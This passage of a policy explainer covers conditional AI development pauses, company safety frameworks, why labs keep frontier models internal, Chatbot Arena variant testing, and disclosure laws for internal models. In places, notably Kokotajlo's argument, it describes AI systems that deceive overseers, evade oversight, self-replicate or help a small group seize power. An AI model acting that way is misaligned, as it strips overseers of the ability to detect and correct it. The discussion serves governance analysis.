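3. The other developers receive notice of the danger and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Under the plan, a company that finds its half-trained model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would stop that line of work and warn the others, who would stop training models likely to gain the same ability. All of them could keep selling older products. Before resuming, the company would have to show, for example, that its safeguards withstand expert attack. Unlike the March letter, the plan gives everyone a specific problem to work on and a test for whether they have solved it.

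Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the plan. In the second, the developers agree among themselves on the conditions for pausing. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any one of them fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pause. The voluntary version is the easiest to start and to abandon, while the legal one needs a legislature to act and a regulator that understands the tests.

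A shared auditor could compare results from several companies' secret models without showing any company the others' models. But a notice of danger still reveals a capability to rivals. Developers that trust the scheme will pause, while the notice gives the rest a reason to speed up. Developers also have a reason to test gently when failing would set them back months, so the quality of the tests matters as much as the promise to stop.

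Competition law is a particular obstacle to a joint pause among leading AI developers, because antitrust rules forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce and a pause could look like such an agreement. It might keep a better product off the market, protect the current leader or give the companies a pretext for sharing business plans. Good intentions are not a complete defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

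The legal risk varies between the four versions. Companies that pause independently face the least risk because they have made no agreement. An agreement among developers carries the most. Hiring a common auditor reduces direct contact between developers but may not remove the risk, because competitors can also collude through a shared agent. A legal duty to pause largely avoids the risk, since the companies would be obeying a statute. A narrow agreement about a specific, documented danger would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, but no court has ruled on either. The question came up again with the pacing plans of 2026.

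### Companies promise to pause on their own

Some companies made conditional promises without requiring their rivals to do the same. In an early example from before GPT-2, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to Tech Brew, as OpenAI closed its 2019 investment deal with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project. OpenAI has never carried out the promise.

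Anthropic published a more detailed policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs. Each level required certain security and safety measures. Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach a level whose measures were not ready, it would pause training until they were. It would test for this during training each time effective computing power grew fourfold. The policy also covered the danger of merely possessing a model. It allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

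OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the two main rules. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. OpenAI would therefore have to stop developing a model that stayed at "critical". OpenAI revised the framework before GPT-6 Astra was rated "critical" in 2026, so that rating did not trigger the 2023 rule.

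Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, with a softer promise to pause development or deployment, or take other measures, if safeguards were not ready in time. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

These promises addressed the main complaint about the open letter by giving companies a reason to stop and something to do before starting again. But each company wrote its own limits, ran most of the tests and judged the results. A company that paused alone would also be the only one held back while its rivals caught up. The companies later weakened several of their promises, partly because of competition.

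### The federal reporting rule

The US government tried to get information before deciding on any limits. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report on powerful models while they were still developing them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to introduce the reporting requirement.

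The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving people to escape their control. A model counted even if its public version had safeguards. Since such abilities are hard to measure in advance, the order used computing power as a temporary test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computer operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

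Companies had to report training under way or planned, how they protected it against attack, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, and describe what they had done about the problems found. Until official guidance on these tests existed, the results had to include any tests for biological weapons, software attacks, influence over real events and self-replication.

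A separate reporting duty covered the largest computing clusters, those theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40%. The government could therefore learn where a large training run might happen, as well as hearing about the run from its developer.

The order mattered for secret testing because the duty to report began when a company planned to train a model, so the company could not avoid it by keeping the model for its own staff. However, the reports went to the government, and the public had no right to see them. The order did not require companies to test for dangerous capabilities or give officials the power to halt training. The threshold was also high for its time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25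 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it did not finish the regulation. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he issued a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites. The federal government lost its general rule for reporting frontier training runs before most companies had trained a model large enough to fall under it. Trump's June 2026 order restored some early access. Developers could invite the government to examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a notable departure for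 an administration that had otherwise favoured deregulation.

### California's veto and the employees' letter

California came close to turning the companies' promises into law when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, or used it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

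Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public false confidence because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection has some force against any threshold based on computing power. The second is based on the assumption that danger depends mostly on how customers use a product, which METR and others dispute for unreleased models. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

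Because developers had few legal duties to report, the public depended heavily on employees for information, as the Indian test had shown. But OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former employees from the agreements.

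On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They wrote that companies knew much about their models' abilities and risks that outsiders did not, but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

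The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to allow open criticism and stop enforcing agreements against it. It also asked them to set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed. The letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that employees should use the anonymous route first once it existed. SB 53 later made some of these protections law in California, covering certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

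## 2025: why companies keep their strongest models quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* with the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, he guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected companies to keep quiet for longer as their models became more useful to them.

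The few publicly known dates roughly fit his guess. OpenAI announced GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, lists others. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and announced it in early 2024. But companies or their staff chose to disclose these cases, so they may not be typical.

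The internal-public gap can also be long for people who want to use a model even when it is short for those who only want to know what AI can do. In 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that the company planned to wait months before releasing the model.

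### What a company gains by silence

Competition is the most obvious reason for a company to keep its strongest model quiet. A company that sells its best model also sells it to competitors, whose engineers can use it to write code and run experiments. The Apollo report argues that the first company to build AGI might gain a lead that nobody could close, so the leading companies may stop selling or discussing their strongest models. It quotes a leaked memo in which Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote that the "final race to AGI" had begun. The memo shows how one executive saw the competition, but it doesn't show that Google hid anything as a result. OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-4's size and training method is better evidence that competition leads to secrecy, because OpenAI gave competition as a reason.

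A model that speeds up research is worth even more to its owner if nobody else has it. By 2024, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Its engineers had a staff-only assistant, Gemini for Google, trained on the company's own data. Meta built a tool, TestGen-LLM, to write software tests for Facebook and Instagram, and used it only internally. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave 2029 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job. If that happens, the Apollo report suggests, a company could go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the revenue from selling access to the model might seem small by comparison.

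In 2025 this was still mostly a forecast. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, and the Google and Meta tools were built around private code that neither company would have shared anyway. But the forecast alone gives a company some reason to be careful about what it sells.

Releasing a model can also take more work than using it internally, because the developer must protect it against a much larger and less trustworthy group of users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment of any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It requires security against theft whether or not OpenAI releases the model. A model with "high" hacking ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. Anthropic's 2024 policy also distinguished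 between public and internal use for models that needed its stricter "ASL-3" protections. A model for general access had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while internal use required access controls and monitoring instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) what it took to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. They also had to decide who deserved an exemption and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have achieved this without a written policy, and he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. A company that keeps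 a model for its own staff can skip much of this work. Safeguards also often make a model less capable, so, according to the Apollo report, companies will probably face some pressure to weaken them internally.

Companies may also keep models secret because they fear how the public or the government would react. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to worry about a backlash and about officials who might slow the project or shut it down. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He gives no example of an AI company hiding a model for this reason, and the motive would be hard to document because a company would be unlikely to admit it. Acharya and Delaney point to the nuclear industry, where the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled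 until 2013. They conclude that AI needs sensible rules before an accident happens. The same history could also lead executives who fear strict rules to hide accidents.

The last incentive is legal. Kwon and Casper found that many duties begin when a product reaches the market, so a company can postpone them by postponing release. It is less certain how many duties a company can postpone this way. The Apollo researchers read more than 20 passed and proposed laws and other legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. A company that relies on the narrower reading risks a court or regulator disagreeing.

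### What it gives up

A company that keeps a frontier model to itself has to cover the cost of training it without revenue from selling access. The Apollo report cites an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4 and a few cents for answering a query. With costs like these, most of the spending comes before the first sale, and each additional customer is cheap to serve. By August 2025, the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion, according to Acharya and Delaney.

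Investors and recruits want evidence that a company is competent, and a strong public model is the easiest evidence to check. Acharya and Delaney warn that strict secrecy measures, such as completely isolated computer networks, may also make it harder to hire people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

Outside users also find faults that employees miss. Public models are usually tested more times and get feedback from a wider range of people, whereas a company may discover an internal model's flaws only when something goes wrong at work. Companies also fix models before launch to avoid embarrassment in front of customers, and the Apollo researchers think this motive is weaker when the only users are colleagues.

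These benefits require different kinds of openness. OpenAI could take credit for its mathematics result, and perhaps attract researchers with it, without letting rivals use the model. To earn revenue or get broad feedback, a company has to let people use its model, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works. A company can therefore announce a model without releasing it, or let people use one in an anonymous test without saying whose it is.

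Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build superintelligence as its first and only product, has gone furthest in giving up these benefits. If it keeps to that plan, it will sell nothing before then, and the public may never use its earlier models. The plan works only as long as investors are willing to fund it. The Apollo researchers thought other companies might also begin keeping their best systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems were in use. OpenAI had not gone that far by September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra despite the model's "critical" rating.

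### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo once thought openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would start an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. By 2025 he thought secrecy was more dangerous.

His argument starts with how few people would know about the system. If a company develops AGI within a secretive internal group, perhaps a few dozen people will have to find out whether the system can be trusted. An equally small group of executives and government officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Earlier secret projects at Google, such as its work on a censored search engine for China, involved so many employees that the news got out. An AGI project could need fewer people, because the AI would do more of the work.

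Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about the project, even if the company's leaders have bad intentions. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already been told that secrecy was needed to keep the technology from China would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Outside scientists would help with the technical judgements, but each would be another person who could leak.

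He then distinguishes ordinary faults from faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Engineers can correct an ordinary fault after it causes trouble, but a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. Kokotajlo expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few faults of the second kind. Even if it produced none, the people in charge would have a system that could help them take over the government, and nobody outside would know enough to object.

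Three things changed his mind about openness. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not a company announced its milestones. He also expected China's government to find out through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed. He notes that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was being kept secret from Congress. Finally, he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He used to think it was enough for good people to reach AGI first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse that power.

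His first reason is the most doubtful. An announcement cannot speed up rivals who are already going as fast as they can, but OpenAI's own forecasters predicted in 2023 that a quieter launch of GPT-4 would make competitors speed up less. Rivals may have been less committed then than by 2025, and neither claim has been tested since. His point about spying applies better to China than to a smaller American company, which has no intelligence service and might learn a lot from an announcement. His argument about oversight is stronger, because it depends only on how few people would be checking the system.

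Kokotajlo suggests that once models reach an agreed score on certain benchmarks, companies should publish the best results of their internal models. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to get closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies should publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that they are not endangering people, and let their employees criticise it in public without prior approval. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He does not want companies to publish their models' weights, because terrorists as well as scientists would get them. He admits that his measures would still let some dangerous people learn things sooner, and he is less confident in them than in his general argument.

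### Security, trade secrets and who should know

Acharya and Delaney consider security a stronger reason for secrecy. A country that wants to catch up with the leading American company gains most by stealing a newly trained model, since the public one is already months old. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to build the next one. Someone who gets into the company's systems might also sabotage a model, which could then pass hidden flaws on to successors it helps train.

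Keeping quiet about a model protects it only a little. Potential thieves already know that the big companies have unreleased models, so protection depends mostly on locks, monitoring and careful staff. These were far from perfect in 2025. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, ranging from deterring hobbyists to withstanding the most capable states. Google said its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level. In 2023, a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

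Acharya and Delaney doubt that competition will fix this. The highest level of protection costs more than one company can easily afford, and it slows work down. Fixing widely used open-source software helps every developer, so each would rather let someone else do it. Good security also takes years to build, so starting after a breach is too late.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for training methods, which help anyone who wants to copy a model, than for statements about what a model can do. Such statements do tell rivals that a task is possible. Kokotajlo thinks a published safety case would mostly tell China things it already knew or that would not help it go faster. His proposal to give thousands of researchers access to internal models is riskier. People can learn about a model from its answers and even train another model on them, though monitoring would catch some of this.

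A company could avoid most of these problems by reporting to the government in confidence, which is roughly what Acharya and Delaney want. They would require companies to tell officials about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. They would also have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models earlier in development. The Apollo report similarly favours writing a system card before internal use begins and sharing it with selected groups, such as cleared staff and government agencies. It suggests that a government could help a company with energy supplies and security in return.

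Kokotajlo's scenario shows the weakness of this compromise. The officials who receive the reports may be the same few people who already support the project and want to keep it secret. Confidential reporting protects trade secrets well, but it does little to increase the number of people who can object. It would work better if the reports also went to an independent agency or to legislators from more than one party.

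Acharya and Delaney think cybersecurity firms could also use the model in the months before release to repair weaknesses before attackers get access to anything similar, as trusted defenders did with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. During this time, defenders need to know what the model can do, so the benefit comes from delaying general access and doesn't require total silence.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

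The companies' written safety policies also addressed competition. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and allowed for the possibility that another developer would release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

In the framework, OpenAI argues that a careless release by another developer could raise the risk of severe harm and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

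Suppose OpenAI's protection is at 90 out of 100 and a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model with protection at 50. If the other conditions are met, OpenAI could go down to 51, but no further. If every other developer adopted the same rule, they could all drop to just above 50, and the least careful company would have set the standard for the whole industry. The condition about overall risk might stop this much earlier, but OpenAI judges that risk itself, at a time when it has a commercial reason to find it small. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, who had organised the 2023 pause letter.

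Secrecy makes the clause harder to apply fairly. OpenAI can test a rival's public model but cannot easily inspect one the rival uses only internally. The framework covers rivals that "develop or release" a dangerous system, while the announcement mentions only release, which is probably all OpenAI will be able to confirm in practice.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its 2023 promise to pause if safeguards were not ready had applied regardless of what competitors did. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safety standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

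Anthropic's main reason is that one developer's restraint doesn't make the world safe if others carry on. It argues that a careful company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models, while the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, in a remark repeated by PC Gamer, that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

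Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. First, the danger levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, with little interest in safety rules. Third, stronger models would need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND says its highest security level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

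Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger levels within two years. He saw no way to protect them from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also thinks the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk, since everyone knew the consequences of declaring a model dangerous. He thinks a lone pause based on unclear evidence might look like a false alarm, though he can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone to warn others would be right.

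Karnofsky differs from his employer, Anthropic, on one point. Anthropic's policy calls the situation a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody wants to do so alone. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and never saw improving coordination as a key goal of such policies.

Anthropic kept some provision for pausing. Its policy now has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The third, about adopting a competitor's better safeguard, is not limited to these models.

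| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
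| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no promise to pause when a careless rival is close behind, a situation that is among the most dangerous in the race models. The first two promises also require evidence about models that rivals may be keeping secret. If OpenAI and Google don't say what they have, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is ahead, so its promise to pause while in the lead will rarely apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which situation it is in.

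Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the old promise. It will publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with some redactions for reasons such as trade secrets. The reports must cover any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, including any that does large-scale research fully autonomously. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because others are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

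Critics disagree about how much this changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. He accepts, though, that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it is better to admit that Anthropic has no fixed point at which it will pause alone than to pretend it has one, but he still blames the company for making promises it was bound to break.

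Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the change will make other developers less likely to trust the next proposal for a conditional pause. A promise to pause can reassure rivals only if they expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes difficult, and Anthropic rewrote its promise as it approached the levels where keeping it would be difficult.

### The best of 27

Outsiders cannot count most secret tests. Chatbot Arena, the site where LMSYS let developers test models under false names, is an exception. Visitors see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

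In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests and collected their own sample between January and March 2025. In that sample they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from universities. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Developers could choose to publish only the score of the variant they liked best. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

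Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good. Only a limited number of people vote on each variant, so its measured score differs from its true score by luck. The standard deviation measures the typical size of this difference. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true score, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or a little under half. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true score.

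This bonus is smaller when there are more votes. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, one standard deviation is about 11 points, so the top scorer of 27 variants gets about 22 points from luck alone. After 3,000 votes, it gets about 13. If the site then collects new votes on the chosen variant, those votes will have only average luck and the bonus will gradually disappear, but the launch and its headlines about the leaderboard may be over by then.

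Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They used simulation to estimate the benefit of more extensive testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. One passage reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and another reports about 100 points from 10.

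The site's operators objected to several of these claims. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was noise. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find variants that really are better.

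The operators' figure for the effect of luck alone is more believable, because it is close to the roughly 14 points that the same calculation gives for 50 equally good variants. But a developer that enters many variants exploits the noise the operators call ordinary, and that noise was enough to move a model four places.

Real differences between variants cause another problem, which new votes do not correct. A developer can tune a variant to please the site's voters and then release something else. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Voters may well have preferred that version, but customers could learn little from its score about the model they could download. LMArena promised to add the downloadable version and tightened its rules.

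Private tests also bring in data. The share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, according to Singh and colleagues. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when the mixture contained none. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, private tests give developers questions from real users before they announce a model, which is also part of the appeal of the anonymous tests companies ran on OpenRouter in 2026.

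The two sides disagree about how secret this testing was. LMArena published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By its count, Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues object that readers of the leaderboard could not see how many variants a company had tried or how the rejected ones had scored, which they needed to know to interpret a particular score.

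Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test anonymously before a release. They want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena defended publishing results only for models the public can use. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A developer with exactly 10 equally good variants would avoid the label and still gain about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

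## 2025 to 2026: what disclosure laws require for models used only inside a company

Companies can rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. By then, California had given such policies some legal force. Governor Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, but the state can fine them for violating the one in effect.

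SB 53 also requires these companies to report on models they use only internally. New York adopted most of the same wording in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Kwon and Casper compared all four and found gaps in how each covers internal models.

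| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest rules generally start at 10^25 operations | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce |
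| What triggers a duty | Training such a model; a review before "extensive" internal use | The same, plus a filing before development | Placing a model on the market, which may include using it internally | Developing such a system |
| What officials learn about internal use | Summaries of risk assessments; critical incidents | The same | Safety framework; serious incidents; perhaps a full model report | Code, training data and weights |
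| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | Department of Energy |
| How fast | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule; incidents in 15 days | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule; incidents in 72 hours | Serious incidents in 2 to 15 days | On request |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day |
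| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Bill |

### Which models count

The two state laws use the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 computer operations, and count fine-tuning as well as the original training run. They apply as soon as a developer starts training a model above that threshold. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, but the clauses on fines for these duties refer only to larger developers.

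The computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to whether it is at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations the same way, Anthropic's reports on internal use under SB 53 don't have to cover those models. The California Legislature expected its definition of a frontier model to become outdated, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

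Both state laws define "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, and giving it to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use. Its public framework must still explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", which might refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

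The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. It applies when a company places a product on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. The rule on general-purpose models, however, mentions only the market. Kwon and Casper apply it to internal models by citing Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving the model tools and access to company servers would usually be enough.

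Recital 97 also weakens this reading by exempting a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that drafts memos probably qualifies, but one that writes training code for the company's next product may not. The Act separately exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers a model made for safety experiments but not one that speeds up commercial development.

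### One model, four laws

A hypothetical company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin and annual revenue of $20 billion. On 1 February 2027 it finishes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Engineers in all three offices use the model to write training code until the end of May, when they replace it with a better one. The company never sells the model, and nothing goes visibly wrong.

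In California, the company would normally have to send the state at least one summary of its internal risk assessments during those four months. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to name the model, give its test scores or list the jobs it does. The company could also choose a slower, reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing. If it reported every six months, its staff could start using the model and retire it between two summaries. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public would probably never hear of the model.

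In New York, the company would need the new office's agreement to choose a slower schedule. It would also have to file a statement of its name, offices, main owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew the statement every two years. New York would therefore know which companies to watch, but the statement doesn't list their models. The office can write rules requiring more information, which makes RAISE easier to strengthen than SB 53.

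In Dublin, the company's duties depend on whether writing training code counts as a purely internal process under Recital 97. If it does, the company has to disclose little or nothing about this model. If it doesn't, the model counts as being on the market, and the company might have to give the EU AI Office a detailed report on the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper say that European regulators would mainly see the company's high-level framework for a purely internal system, because the Code ties the detailed report to market placement. That is hard to reconcile with their own reading of the recital, under which internal use can amount to market placement.

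The Risk Evaluation Act would give officials the deepest access, since the Energy Department could request a model's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know that the model existed. The bill would also forbid a company to deploy a system if it hasn't taken part in the evaluation programme. However, "deploy" means letting the system out of the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't affect a company that uses its model only internally.

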